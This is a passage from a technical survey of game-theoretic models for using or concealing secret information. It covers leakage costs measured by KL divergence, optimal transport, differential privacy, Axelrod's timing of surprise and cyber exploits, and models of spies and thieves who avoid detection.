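Boursier and Perchet first prove that the problem is convex when leakage is measured by an f-divergence. An f-divergence between a posterior p<sub>x</sub> and a prior p has the form Σ<sub>k</sub> p(k) × f( p<sub>x</sub>(k)/p(k) ), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives KL. Convexity means that the objective for a blend of two strategies is never higher than the weighted average of their objectives, so a descent algorithm will reach the best strategy instead of getting stuck at a worse local minimum.

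This solves the problem if he has a short list of possible actions. If his actions vary continuously, the computer has to approximate them with a grid, which grows very fast. Ten points for each of six adjustable quantities already make a million actions.

By a second theorem, when there are K possible secrets, he needs at most K + 2 actions to come as close as he likes to the lowest cost. A strategy affects the total only through K + 1 averages, which are the average cost and the average posterior for each of the K secrets. Each average posterior must equal the prior. By a theorem of Carathéodory, any average of points with K + 1 coordinates is also an average of at most K + 2 of them. For two secrets the limit is four actions, and the example above used two.

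However, he doesn't know in advance which K + 2 actions to use, and choosing the actions and their probabilities together makes the problem non-convex.

With KL as the measure, the problem also becomes one of *optimal transport*, the well-studied problem of moving piles of sand into holes at the lowest cost. Each secret is a pile whose size is its prior probability, and each action is a hole whose size is how often he plays it. Moving a unit of sand from pile k to hole x costs c(x, k). A transport plan sets how much of each pile goes to each hole, which is the same as a randomised strategy.

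The expected KL divergence is the *mutual information* between the secret and the action, which is 0 when the action doesn't depend on the secret. Computer scientists often add a mutual-information term to transport problems just to make them much faster to solve, but the leakage problem already includes this term.

The standard method for solving these problems is the Sinkhorn algorithm. Suppose that A has a prior of 0.6 and B of 0.4, that λ is 1, and that the informed player wants to find his best strategy among those that use each action half the time. He sets up a table with a row for each action and a column for each secret, and then:

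1. He fills each cell with the weight e<sup>−c/λ</sup>, which is 1 where the action fits the secret and 0.37 where it doesn't.
2. He multiplies each row by whatever number makes it add up to the intended frequency of that action, 0.5.
3. He multiplies each column by whatever number makes it add up to the prior of that secret, 0.6 or 0.4.
4. This upsets the rows a little, so he repeats the second and third steps until rows and columns are both right.

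The rows add up to 0.55 and 0.45 after one pass, and to 0.51 and 0.49 after two. The strategy converges to playing the fitting action with probability 0.68 if the secret is A and 0.77 if it is B, at a total cost of 0.39.

The algorithm takes the frequencies of the actions as given, but equal frequencies are not the best choice here. If he plays A's action 72% of the time, the cost falls to 0.36. An outer search therefore has to adjust the frequencies, and the actions themselves if they can vary, and rerun the Sinkhorn steps after each adjustment. This search can get stuck at a strategy that no small change improves but that is not the best.

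Boursier and Perchet compared several search methods on 200 random problems whose loss was linear in the action. A method built for differences of convex functions found the best solutions, but it works only on special problems such as these. The Sinkhorn search improved as λ rose, and it beat a direct search over the K + 2 actions and their probabilities. None of the methods is guaranteed to find the optimum. The journal version, *Utility/privacy trade-off as regularized optimal transport* (2022), keeps the same formulation and application to auctions.

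### A bidder in repeated auctions

In that application, a bidder's secret is how much advertising space is worth to him on average. The average is equally likely to be any of ten evenly spaced values up to 1. The value of each space follows an exponential distribution with that average, so most spaces are worth less than the average and a few are worth much more. His one rival bids truthfully and has values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Because the seller watches many auctions, the bidder's "action" is his whole pattern of bids, which is represented by a small neural network.

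Earlier researchers had worked out how to bid against a seller who follows a known scheme. But a seller who knows the bidder is using this strategy can infer the bidder's secret from it and change the scheme. The leakage price is meant to protect the bidder from this.

At a price of about 0.001 the bidder reveals his type. At 0.01 the best strategy found reveals it only partly. Neighbouring types share bidding patterns, so the seller learns only roughly what the bidder is worth. This strategy earns 8% more than hiding everything. Revenue and leakage both fall sharply at a price near 0.05, and at high prices the bidder bids the same way whatever his type. A single moderate bidding pattern probably corresponds to the compromise action in the example above.

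Bidders with high average values hide more than bidders with low ones, because they lose less revenue by hiding and everyone pays the same price for leakage. A low-value bidder's revenue depends heavily on having the right bidding pattern, so he loses a lot by borrowing one that suits other types.

The 8% revenue figure comes from a simulation in which the seller never learns from the bids and raises the floor in response. The simulation therefore doesn't test whether a price of 0.05, or any other, matches the harm that leakage would do. The bidder has to find the right price some other way.

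### Where the price comes from

In a repeated game of pure conflict, the price of leaked information can be derived from the opponent's best replies rather than assumed. Two games from the previous section, Reveal and Hide, show why a fixed price can mislead. In the first round, playing the matching move with probability x earns 5x points on average in either game, and it leaks as much information in one as in the other. A player who uses a fixed λ will therefore play the same way in both. But if there are two rounds, he should reveal everything at once in Reveal and nothing in Hide, so the correct price is 0 in Reveal and infinite in Hide.

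The right price also changes during the game. In Hide with four rounds, a leakage price of about 17 points per unit would lead the player to the best first-round strategy, but the price should be 0 in the last round.

*Privacy Games* (Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan, 2020) studies leakage whose cost comes from payments that the opponent collects. In its example, a car insurer offers a customer a free coupon for either an eyewear shop or a car race. The customer wants the coupon that suits him, but his choice may reveal that he has poor eyesight or likes to drive fast. The insurer then acts on what it has learned, and the customer pays it an amount that depends on how well it has judged him.

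In one version she states a probability for each type, and receives more the higher the probability she gave to the true type. Chen and colleagues show that if the coupon's value lies within a certain range, the customer randomises the request so that she is equally confident of the type it suggests, whichever request she sees.

The two-action example is a case of this game. Suppose the coupon is worth 1, and the customer pays the insurer a constant plus ln q, where q is the probability she gave to his true type. If a request leads her to give probability q to the type it suits, he pays ln q (plus the constant) after an honest request and ln(1 − q) after a misleading one. He will randomise only if the extra payment for honesty, ln(q/(1 − q)), equals the value of the coupon. This gives q = 0.73, the same value as at λ = 1. Multiplying all the payments by λ has the same effect as a leakage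 price of λ. So the KL charge is exactly right against at least one kind of opponent, and in that case λ is the scale of her winnings.

Customers behave quite differently under other payments. If the insurer receives a fixed sum for guessing the type correctly, and the coupons have fixed values, at least one type of customer never randomises. If the insurer may also decline to guess and take a small certain payment, both types randomise for some parameter values, but for others at least one type doesn't. Chen and colleagues were surprised that such small changes to the payments could reverse the customer's behaviour. In every version, a customer who values the coupon more than he fears the loss asks for the one he wants.

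So an informed player can't use a formula that penalises leakage to work out how large the penalty should be, or even whether to randomise. He needs outside evidence about how the other side uses what it learns. For instance, a bidder might compare the price floors he faces after periods when his bids reveal information with those he faces after periods when they don't.

### Caps instead of prices

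Another way to handle an unknown opponent is to limit leakage and ignore any harm from leakage below the limit. *Bayesian privacy* (Eilat, Eliaz and Mu, 2021) applies this to a seller who offers a menu of qualities and prices. Without a limit, under standard conditions, every buyer's choice from the most profitable menu reveals exactly how much he values quality. In the model, a regulator does not let any purchase move the seller's belief by more than κ, measured by KL divergence.

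The best menu then sorts buyers into a finite number of groups, and it obeys the limit if and only if each group contains at least a fraction e<sup>−κ</sup> of buyers. If κ = 1, that fraction is 37%, so the menu can have at most two items. The regulator can check compliance by counting how many people bought each item, without knowing anything about the seller's beliefs.

A price and a cap can lead to the same strategy. In the two-action example, the player chooses the fitting action with probability 0.73 under either a price of 1 or a cap of 0.11 on expected leakage. The strategies differ when the stakes change. If the loss from the wrong action rises from 1 to 2, the player facing the price raises that probability to 0.88 and leaks about three times as much, while the capped player stays at 0.73. If the loss falls to 1/2, the player facing the price drops to 0.62, while the capped player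 still leaks 0.11 for half the benefit. Boursier and Perchet object to caps because the player reveals as much as the cap allows, however little he gains from it.

This is true of a cap on average leakage, but Eilat and colleagues find that a seller may not use all of a cap on each separate purchase, because she must divide buyers into a whole number of groups. If buyers' valuations are spread evenly and costs are quadratic, a seller under a limit of 0.7 divides buyers into two equal groups, and raising the limit to 1 gains her nothing.

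A cap suits the regulator because she is protecting buyers who may not realise what their purchases reveal, and because she can't predict how a company will use data in future. An informed player acting for himself at least knows what he stands to gain, and a price lets him use that knowledge.

### Protection against any observer

*Differential privacy* goes further by limiting what anyone could learn, whatever they believed beforehand. A procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>. Statisticians use it to publish facts about a population while concealing each member's data.

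The simplest such procedure is *randomised response*, which dates from the 1960s. Each person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with some fixed probability above 1/2, and otherwise gives the opposite answer. The best strategy in the two-action example has exactly this form. At λ = 1 the odds of the fitting action are 0.73 to 0.27, a ratio of e, so the strategy is 1-differentially private. For other values of λ in that example, ε is 1/λ. Under differential privacy, however, the player fixes ε first, regardless of what he could gain by revealing more. Boursier and Perchet regard this as too strict for economic problems, in which it is sometimes best to reveal everything. They also point out that a client with a single fact to protect, such as its profit margin, wants to use that fact.

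*Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design* (Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky, 2018) raises a different problem with using mutual information to measure privacy loss. Alice is making Bob a sandwich and asks whether he prefers rye or wholewheat. Bob is equally likely to prefer either, and would rather she didn't know which. If he answers truthfully, the mutual information between his preference and his answer is at its maximum. If he answers at random, it is 0, but he gets the wrong sandwich half the time. Alice hears "rye" half the time in either case, so unless she knows Bob's strategy, she can't tell whether his answer is truthful or random. The formula therefore assigns a truthful Bob the maximum privacy loss even though Alice may not have learned his preference.

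The objection applies equally to the KL charge, which uses the posterior of an opponent who knows the strategy. A cautious player may still prefer to assume such an opponent, and a random answer would keep Bob's taste secret even if Alice knew his method. But a player whose opponent knows less will give up more of his payoff for secrecy than he needs to.

Nissim and colleagues assume only that the harm is no greater than v × ε, where v reflects how much a person cares about privacy, so they don't need to estimate it. In their example, a publisher asks each reader to name their favourite magazine and gives them a free copy of the one they name. The publisher announces only a winner, chosen at random with odds that strongly favour magazines with more votes. If a reader's true favourite is worth at least g more to them than any other magazine, they should answer honestly whenever ε is less than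 g/v.

For readers with g = 2 and v = 10, that means an ε below 0.2. The announcement still identifies the popular choice fairly well: with two magazines and an ε of 0.2, the chance of announcing one that trails by 50 votes or more is under 0.7%. Each reader has so little influence on the result that he doesn't need to know exactly what it might reveal. An informed player facing a single opponent can't use this solution, because there are no other people's choices to obscure his own.

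### When leakage is the whole game

Computer security researchers often study secrets that the defender does not want to use, such as passwords and encryption keys. In *Information Leakage Games*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2017) treat leakage as the entire payoff, which the attacker tries to maximise and the defender tries to minimise.

In their example, Don wants to find out whether he is richer than Alice without letting her learn how much money he has. A trusted server compares their two figures, each of which is 0 or 1, and sends Don the answer, which Alice may intercept. Don can have the server run either a program that reports whether his figure is at most hers or one that reports whether it is at least hers. If Alice knows that he always uses the "at most" program, she can enter 0 and learn his figure from the answer. If he always uses the "at least" program, she can learn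 it by entering 1.

Don should therefore toss a coin to choose between the programs and keep the result secret. Suppose his figure is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If Alice could see which program ran, she would learn the figure half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of half a bit (one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely). If she can't see which program ran, she learns 0.31 bits on average. In ordinary games, a mixed strategy's expected payoff is the average of the payoffs of the strategies it mixes, but here hiding the coin toss makes the leakage lower than the average. This property, called convexity, also makes the leakage-price problem convex.

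Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2018) do account for running time in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition*. A program that checks a password one bit at a time and stops at the first error is fast, but an attacker can infer from its running time how many bits she got right. A program that always checks every bit is secure but slow. They find that checking the bits in a random order balances speed and security well. The defender's choices in these games don't depend on the secret, however, so the games offer no direct guidance to a trader or bidder who wants to profit from what he knows.

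### Whether all leaks are alike

KL divergence measures how much the opponent's probabilities have changed, but not what she can do with them. Suppose a bidder's average value is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. One bidding pattern narrows it to 0.9 or 1, and another narrows it to 0.1 or 1. Each leaks ln 5, or about 1.61 units, but a seller setting a floor price would much rather know that the value is 0.9 or 1 than that it is 0.1 or 1.

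The same weakness affects the result that high-value bidders hide more. In the simulation they do so because they give up little by hiding, but common sense suggests that they also have more to lose from discovery. Eilat and colleagues note that a seller may profit more from identifying buyers with high valuations than from identifying buyers with low ones. A charge that reflected this would give high-value bidders a second reason to hide.

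Other measures of leakage exist, and the choice among them can matter as much as the price. *Min-entropy* leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any secret's probability has risen. *Total variation* is the amount of probability that has moved from some secrets to others. In the two-action example these are ln(2x) and x − 1/2. This is the best chance of the fitting action under each of them:

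| Price λ | KL divergence | Total variation | Min-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under KL he always randomises with tilted odds. Under total variation and min-entropy he either reveals everything or hides everything, switching at prices of 1 and 0.72 respectively. The units differ, so λ isn't directly comparable across columns. Even so, the example's main practical lesson seems to be to reveal part of the secret, and that advice depends on the shape of the KL curve.

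Some measures take the opponent's goals into account. Alvim and colleagues define the vulnerability of a secret as how useful the attacker's knowledge is to her, and their results hold for any continuous, convex function of her belief. The most a seller could earn at each belief is such a function. A bidder who knew this function could charge himself for the seller's actual gain instead of using KL, but he would again need to know how she will respond.

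### Protecting one fact and using the rest

Often only part of what a player knows is sensitive. *Privacy-Preserving Signals* (Strack and Yang, 2024) studies signals that leave the probability of certain protected facts unchanged but may reveal anything else. In a 2023 draft, they use the example of a bank that wants to predict whether applicants will default on a loan but may not use their race, gender or age.

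Leaving the protected facts out of the calculation isn't enough to hide them, because other information may be correlated with them. Suppose the risk of default is spread evenly between 0 and 20% in one group and between 10% and 50% in another. A risk of 40% would show that the applicant belonged to the second group. Reporting the applicant's rank within her own group solves this. The middle applicant has a risk of 10% in the first group and 30% in the second, but a rank of 50% in both. Each rank is equally common in both groups, so nobody can infer the group from it, but it still separates safer applicants from riskier ones within each group.

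Strack and Yang prove that every signal of this kind is a blurred version of a rank signal, possibly with the ranks rearranged within each group. For an informed player, using only such signals amounts to putting an infinite leakage price on one fact and a price of zero on the others. This avoids treating all information alike, but he must be able to say which facts are dangerous.

They also apply the result to Bayesian persuasion by a sender who must not disclose the protected fact. The sender's best signal comes from combining the stretched-string method of the previous section with an optimal transport problem. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) gives a formula that does not require solving a transport problem and accounts for whatever the public already knows.

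Protecting a fact completely can mean withholding useful information. Xu and Zhao (2025), in *Privacy-Constrained Signals*, therefore allow a limited amount of leakage, and their framework covers differential privacy and the caps of Eilat and colleagues as special cases. Suppose the two groups of applicants are the same size, and the rules let the probability that an applicant belongs to either group move from 50% to anywhere between 40% and 60%. The bank first releases a hint that moves this probability to one of those limits and reveals as little else as possible. It then recalculates the ranks using the hint and reports them, which reveals nothing more about the group. The hint has to come first and reveal so little because the bank can't take back what it has released, but in the second step it can add whatever is still safe to tell.

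## Theory: when to use a secret that use may destroy

Some occasions for using a secret matter far more than others, but the theory so far mostly treats them as equally important. A single use can also end the advantage. An army that has turned an enemy spy into a double agent can have him send home minor truths for years and then one major lie. The enemy will probably never trust him again, so the army wants to save the lie for the battle that matters most. But it doesn't know when that battle will come, and the enemy may discover he is a double agent in the meantime.

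### Waiting for a good enough occasion

Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, treated double agents, cracked codes, spies and new weapons as examples of one problem. Each lets a government surprise an opponent, but using it usually risks exposing it. The government must therefore decide whether the event at hand is important enough to justify the risk.

Axelrod illustrated the choice with a die game in which the player decides how high a roll to wait for. The player wins an average of $7 by accepting the first roll, $7.80 by waiting for a two or better, and $8.25, the highest average, by waiting for a three or better. The average then falls to $8 for a four or better and $6 for a five or better, and a player who waits for a six loses $3 on average. A game that charges $3.50 a roll and pays $3 a spot on the accepted roll would give these averages. For example, waiting for a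 three or better takes 1.5 rolls on average, which cost $5.25, and the accepted roll averages 4.5 spots, which pay $13.50.

Axelrod proved that the best policy in his model, where the stakes don't depend on the player's choices, is always a *threshold*, a level of stakes above which the player acts. He also showed that a threshold may not be best if the stakes of one event affect the odds of what comes next. Suppose that a crisis with stakes of 3 always leads to a war with stakes of 20, while one with stakes of 2 always leads to lasting calm. The player should then use the secret at 2 but save it for the war at 3.

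The stakes have to be defined as what the secret could achieve on a given occasion. Axelrod points out that a trick for misleading the enemy about tanks is worth little in a battle fought mainly in the air.

### Stealth and persistence

In 2014 Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to secret ways of breaking into a rival's computers, many of which depend on software flaws that the rival hasn't discovered. Using such a method may alert the rival, who then repairs the flaw. She may also repair it before anyone has used it. Axelrod and Iliev describe these two risks with two probabilities:

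- *Stealth*, S, is the chance that the secret still works next year if its holder uses it now.
- *Persistence*, P, is the chance that it still works next year if he doesn't.

Each year the holder sees the current stakes, but he knows only the probability of each level in future years. He picks a threshold T and uses the secret whenever the stakes reach it. Let q be the chance that the stakes reach T in any given year, and G the average stake when they do. A payoff next year is worth w times as much to him as the same payoff now, where w is less than 1.

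Let V be the value of holding a working secret. If he uses it this year, he gains G on average and keeps a secret worth V next year with probability S. If he doesn't, he gains nothing and keeps it with probability P. So

V = q × (G + wSV) + (1 − q) × wPV.

Moving every term that contains V to the left gives

V = qG / [ (1 − wP) + q × w(P − S) ].

Suppose the stakes each year equal the roll of a die, w is 0.9, P is 0.8 and S is 0.4. If he acts on a three or higher, q is 2/3 and G is 4.5, so V is 3/(0.28 + 0.24), or 5.77. The last column of this table shows how often the secret stops working before he uses it.

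| Acts on a roll of | Chance of acting in a year | Average stake when he acts | Value of the secret | Chance it lapses unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 | 3.5 | 5.47 | 0 |
| 2 or more | 5/6 | 4 | 5.75 | 4% |
| 3 or more | 2/3 | 4.5 | 5.77 | 9% |
| 4 or more | 1/2 | 5 | 5.43 | 17% |
| 5 or more | 1/3 | 5.5 | 4.58 | 29% |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6 | 2.94 | 50% |

Saving the secret for the best occasion loses almost half its value, while using it every year loses only 5%. The loss from waiting is larger because half the time the best occasion comes too late.

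### What raises or lowers the threshold

The holder should act whenever the current stake plus what he expects to keep is at least what he would keep by waiting, that is, when s + wSV ≥ wPV. The lowest stake worth acting on is therefore

s* = w(P − S)V.

In the example this is 0.36 × 5.77, or 2.08, so he just barely passes up a two.

Under the best policy, V also equals wPV plus the average amount by which the stakes exceed s*, counting years below s* as zero. Combining the two equations gives

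s* × (1 − wP) / [ w(P − S) ] = average excess of the stakes over s*.

As s* rises, the left side rises and the right side falls, so they meet at a single point. Higher stealth increases the fraction on the left, which lowers s*. Higher persistence or a larger w (a more patient holder) decreases the fraction, which raises s*. Adding rare, very large stakes increases the right side, which also raises s*.

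In Axelrod and Iliev's calculations for the die, when stealth (S) is half of persistence (P), the holder should act on any roll if P is 0.4 or less. He should wait for a two or better if P is between 0.5 and 0.7, a three or better if P is 0.8 or 0.9, and a four or better if P is 1, meaning an unused secret never lapses. With P fixed at 0.8, he should wait for a three or better if S is 0.4 or less, but act on any roll if S is 0.7 or more.

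A die that pays 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 illustrates rare large stakes. With the earlier values of w, P and S, the best policy is to act on the top three faces, which is worth 20.3. Waiting for the top face alone is worth 15.7, or 77% of the best policy's value, compared with 51% on the ordinary die. At the other extreme, a criminal who sells stolen credit card numbers faces much the same stakes every day, so he should use his method at once and for as long as it works.

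Whether to use a secret also depends on the time between opportunities. Suppose a broken code has a 90% chance of lasting through any one year. If opportunities to use it come once a month, it has a 99% chance of surviving from one to the next, but if they come every five years, the chance is 59%. Axelrod notes that a government expecting a long peace therefore has reason to use such a secret for smaller things, such as influencing which weapons its rival buys.

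The model also implies that a country that has suffered only minor intrusions can't conclude that its rivals have nothing worse, because they may be saving it. Axelrod argued that leaders tend to be overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. Axelrod and Iliev add that a busy market in software flaws makes it more likely that someone else will find a given flaw and sell it to the target. This lowers persistence, so holders should use the flaws they know about sooner and when less is at stake.

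### How much precision the model needs

An academic at the University of Kent wrote on a university blog that Axelrod and Iliev's model requires its user to guess some probabilities and then measure things that nobody can measure, such as the effect of an attack.

The objection about probabilities is weaker than it looks, because a threshold close to the best one gives almost the same value. If the holder in the die example thinks stealth is 0.6 when it is 0.4, he will act on a two and get 5.75 instead of 5.77. If he wrongly believes that an unused secret lasts for ever, he will wait for a four and lose about 6%. He can also draw on studies of how long software flaws stay secret, which a later section covers.

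Measuring the stakes is harder. Axelrod and Iliev call this the greatest need for further research, because the gains and losses include political effects and the target's increased vigilance. Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, say the stakes are too poorly defined to be useful, and that in a polarised political climate every situation looks high-stakes. They also object that the model leaves out the losses that follow exposure, such as the diplomatic damage after allegations that the United States had tapped German Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. They argue that the model may therefore encourage governments to use cyber weapons "early and often".

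The threshold formula can include such losses. In the die example, each use exposes the secret with probability 0.6. If exposure causes a loss of 5, the average loss per use is 3, which the holder subtracts from every stake. His best policy is to wait for a roll of at least four instead of at least three, and the value of the secret falls from 5.77 to 2.17. Leaving out the losses therefore makes a government act too early, as Paulson and Griffin feared, but correcting this requires only an estimate of the loss from exposure.

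### Choosing a launch date

Paulson and Griffin's own model suits a different kind of secret, such as a hidden program that goes on collecting information after its owner installs it. The owner chooses a launch date τ. From then on the program brings in a gain G(t) in each period while it stays hidden, and a loss L(t), a negative number, in each period after discovery. Its value is

V(τ) = (Pw)<sup>τ</sup> G(τ) + Σ<sub>t>τ</sub> w<sup>t</sup> × [ S<sup>t−τ</sup> × E G(t) + (1 − S<sup>t−τ</sup>) × E L(t) ].

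Here S<sup>t−τ</sup> is the chance that the program is still hidden at time t, and E stands for an expected value.

Paulson and Griffin prove that, when gains and losses are constant or fade at a steady rate after launch, the owner should launch at once if doing so has a positive value, and otherwise never. Suppose w is 0.9 and the program gains 5 a year while hidden but loses 2 a year forever once discovered. With stealth of 0.8, launching now is worth 5 in total. With stealth of 0.7, it is worth −1.1, and the owner should scrap the program. Using this rule requires a much better estimate of stealth than using the threshold model does.

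Their formula multiplies only the first gain by the chance that the program still works at launch, so it wrongly counts later gains and losses from programs that stopped working before launch. Multiplying every term by persistence turns V(τ) into (Pw)<sup>τ</sup> × V(0), and the rule still holds because delay only shrinks the total. The rule depends on the assumption that no better occasion will come, which is also why Axelrod and Iliev's credit card thief doesn't wait.

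Paulson and Griffin also let the gain move up or down by a fixed step each period, with equal probability. They simulated 10,000 such paths over ten periods and recorded the best launch date on each. The best date was usually the last one with steps of 5, and usually around the first period with steps of 50. They conclude that uncertainty about future gains favours an early launch.

But they picked each best date by looking at the whole path, which no owner can do in advance. An owner who decides day by day can wait, see which way the gain moves, and give up if it falls below zero. Suppose the gain is 5 today, using the secret always destroys it, and the owner has only one more chance, tomorrow. After discounting and the risk of losing the secret, a gain tomorrow is worth 0.72 times the same gain today. If the gain is equally likely to rise or fall by 1, waiting is worth 3.6 and he should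 act now. If it is equally likely to rise or fall by 50, waiting is worth 0.72 × 55 / 2, or 19.8, so greater uncertainty is a reason for him to wait.

### Suspicion that builds up

In all these models a secret either works or doesn't. In Wang's model, from the first section, the opponent instead grows suspicious gradually and quits once her estimate of the informed player's success rate exceeds a limit, c. The informed player gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a deliberate miss, and he discounts payoffs by a factor of δ per round. The opponent's prior is a Beta distribution, so she estimates his success rate as if she had seen α correct guesses and β misses before play began.

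The best plan is easiest to understand as a budget. If c is 1/3, she stays as long as the misses are at least double the correct guesses. Each miss adds one credit to his balance, each correct guess subtracts two, and she quits when the balance falls below zero. If she starts with an estimate of 1/4, based on one imagined correct guess and three imagined misses, his opening balance is one credit.

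He should never miss while he can afford a correct guess, because moving a success earlier brings the payoff forward and leaves the later balance unchanged. That leaves three plans to consider:

1. He guesses correctly at once. Her estimate rises to 2/5 and she quits, so he gets 1.
2. He misses once, which gives him two credits, and then guesses correctly twice. The first success uses up the credits and the second makes her quit. He gets δ + δ<sup>2</sup>.
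3. He misses once and guesses correctly once, then repeats two misses and a success for ever. She never quits, and he gets δ / (1 − δ<sup>3</sup>).

| Discount factor δ | Take everything at once | Miss once, then take everything | Stay below the limit for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **1** | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 1 | **1.19** | 1.07 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.44 | **1.64** |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.71 | **3.32** |

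The second plan beats the first when δ + δ<sup>2</sup> exceeds 1, which requires δ above about 0.618. The third beats the second when δ<sup>2</sup> + δ<sup>3</sup> exceeds 1, which requires δ above about 0.755. At that second threshold, he is just willing to accept two misses to get two successes instead of one.

The same reasoning covers any limit of the form 1/(m + 1), for a whole number m. A success then costs m credits and the opening balance is β − mα, which must not be negative, or she would quit before the game began. Let k be the remainder when β is divided by m, and let z<sub>n</sub> be the discount factor at which z<sup>n</sup> + z<sup>n+1</sup> = 1. He first takes every success he can afford, which leaves him with k credits. After that he should:

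- take one last success if δ is below z<sub>m−k</sub>
- miss m − k times and then take two successes if δ is between z<sub>m−k</sub> and z<sub>m</sub>
- stay within the limit for ever if δ is above z<sub>m</sub>.

(Wang's printed lemma has the condition on the opening balance the wrong way round, and one subscript in the theorem is wrong.)

The middle plan exists only because her prior can leave him part of the way to his next success. When k is 0, her prior gives him no head start, and the middle plan is never strictly best. For example, with a limit of 1/3 and an initial estimate of 1/5, he takes one success immediately, then either takes another and ends the game or stays below the limit forever.

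Patience is harder to justify against a more suspicious opponent, because the secret's holder has to wait longer between successes. With a limit of 1/10, staying within it for ever is best only if δ is above about 0.93, and with a limit of 1/100, δ has to be above 0.993.

Wang suggests several extensions, two of which bring the model closer to Axelrod and Iliev's. One adds a chance that the game ends for unrelated reasons, as when a university makes everyone change their passwords every year. A 20% chance of this in each round lowers the effective discount factor from 0.9 to 0.72. In the example with an estimate of 1/4 and a limit of 1/3, the player should then switch from the third plan to the second.

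The other extension is to let the rewards vary, in which case he should sometimes miss even when the limit allows him to succeed. Suppose each reward is the roll of a die and he is extremely patient. A limit of 1/3 lets him succeed in a third of the rounds. If he succeeds whenever the limit allows, his average reward is 1.17 a round. If he saves his successes for fives and sixes, it is close to 1.83.

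### Opponents who follow fixed rules

Axelrod and Iliev's model treats stealth and persistence as fixed, regardless of how the holder has behaved. A rival who understood the model would expect surprises when the stakes were high and prepare for them. The sociologist Erving Goffman argued that nothing ought to be trusted when the stakes are high enough. Axelrod disagreed, arguing that even then a government has to trust something.

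Even partial caution by the rival changes the best policy. If the rival in the die example is alert enough on fives and sixes to halve what the secret can gain, those rolls are worth only 2.5 and 3, and the holder should use the secret on any roll except a one. The secret's value falls to 4.17, and a four becomes the most valuable roll to use it on.

Because Wang's opponent only counts successes, she misses the pattern in their timing. Under the patient plan with a limit of 1/3, he succeeds exactly once in every three rounds. Someone who was really guessing, with a one-in-three chance each round, would do this in a given block of three rounds with probability 4/9, and in ten blocks in a row with probability 0.0003. An opponent who checked for regularity could expose him within thirty rounds.

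He could hide the pattern by behaving like a real guesser and deciding at random whether to succeed, but a lucky run may still push her estimate of his success rate over the limit. If he succeeds a quarter of the time, her estimate starts at 1/4 and her limit is 1/3, the chance that she eventually quits is 5/9. She would be just as likely to quit on an innocent guesser with that success rate, which suggests that her rule isn't sensible for her either. Wang's choice of prior adds to the difficulty because it doesn't let her assign any definite probability to his being able to read her perfectly.

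### Opponents who reason

Wang therefore sketches a game in which the opponent has payoffs of her own. It extends a two-round hide-and-seek experiment by Lee, described in a later section, to an unlimited number of rounds. In each round, the opponent hides in one of n places and a seeker chooses where to look. An informed seeker sees her choice first, while an uninformed one picks at random. If he finds her, he gains a and she loses a. If he doesn't, she gains b, which is smaller than a. After each round she can leave, and both then get nothing from that point on.

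When the hider is nearly sure that the seeker is uninformed, an informed seeker finds her every time, and she stays because she attributes being found to luck. Once she is less sure, both randomise. In Wang's model, the informed seeker then succeeds just often enough that the hider expects to gain nothing by staying, so the overall chance of being found must be b/(a + b).

Suppose there are four places, a is 2 and b is 1, so that she tolerates being found a third of the time. If she believes with probability 0.8 that the seeker is uninformed, an informed seeker should find her with probability 2/3. Finding her lowers her probability that he is uninformed to 0.6, and missing raises it to 0.9, which lets him find her for certain in the next round. Deliberate misses still make her more confident that he is uninformed, as in the simpler model, and the limit of 1/3 now follows from her payoffs.

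She has to leave often enough after being found to keep him from succeeding every time. If V(found) and V(missed) are what the game is worth to him after each result, provided she stays, he will randomise only if

a + δ × (1 − chance she leaves) × V(found) = δ × V(missed).

(Wang's version leaves out the immediate gain a and the discount factor.) Wang did not solve this game.

Ekström, Lindensjö and Olofsson (2020) solved a related problem in *How to detect a salami slicer*. A salami slicer steals many small amounts, for example by rounding down thousands of transactions and keeping the pennies. In the paper, a thief may be taking small amounts from an account whose balance also rises and falls at random. The owner sees only the balance and doesn't know whether there is a thief, but at any time she can pay a fixed cost M to shut out any thief. The paper also mentions a spy stealing classified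 documents as another example.

In equilibrium the thief sets his rate of theft according to how suspicious she currently is. Let p be her probability that a thief exists, λ his rate of theft and v(p) what he can expect to steal in future. An extra dollar stolen raises p by λ × p(1 − p), because a missing dollar is stronger evidence when she expects a thief to take more. That costs him future thefts, and in equilibrium the cost exactly equals the dollar gained:

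λ × p(1 − p) × |v′(p)| = 1.

The slope v′(p) measures how much he loses as her suspicion grows. It acts like the penalty for leaked information in the previous section, but it comes from the game itself and changes with her belief. Her suspicion tends to rise gradually while he steals at the equilibrium rate, and to fall when he pauses.

If the cost of acting, M, is at most √π / (2√r), where r is the discount rate, the owner's best response is to shut the thief out as soon as her suspicion reaches a fixed level. At a discount rate of 5% a year, this limit is about four times the size of a typical yearly fluctuation in the balance. If M is higher, Ekström and colleagues find an equilibrium in which she chooses the moment partly at random. They describe the model as stylised, since the thief is either active throughout or absent, and the owner can't do anything short of shutting him out.

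Governments often have reasons to put up with some spying, which would explain a limit like the one in Wang's model. *Spies in a Barrel* (bin Oslan and Johnson, 2024) models a state that can learn about foreign agents from their actions in earlier periods. The agents hold back to avoid discovery, and the state intervenes only when spying exceeds a level that both sides tacitly accept. That level depends partly on how well the state can detect spies and how much it values future good relations with the other country.

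The holder of the secret can also be the defender. In *When to Deceive*, Yang and Zhu (2025) study a network owner who can plant decoys to mislead intruders, but the decoys cost money and may lose their effect over time. They model how an intruder's beliefs and behaviour develop under each kind of decoy, then use the results to choose which kind to deploy and when. Because the intruder adapts to what she sees, how quickly a decoy loses its effect depends partly on the choices both sides make.

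## Theory: trading on a secret or announcing it

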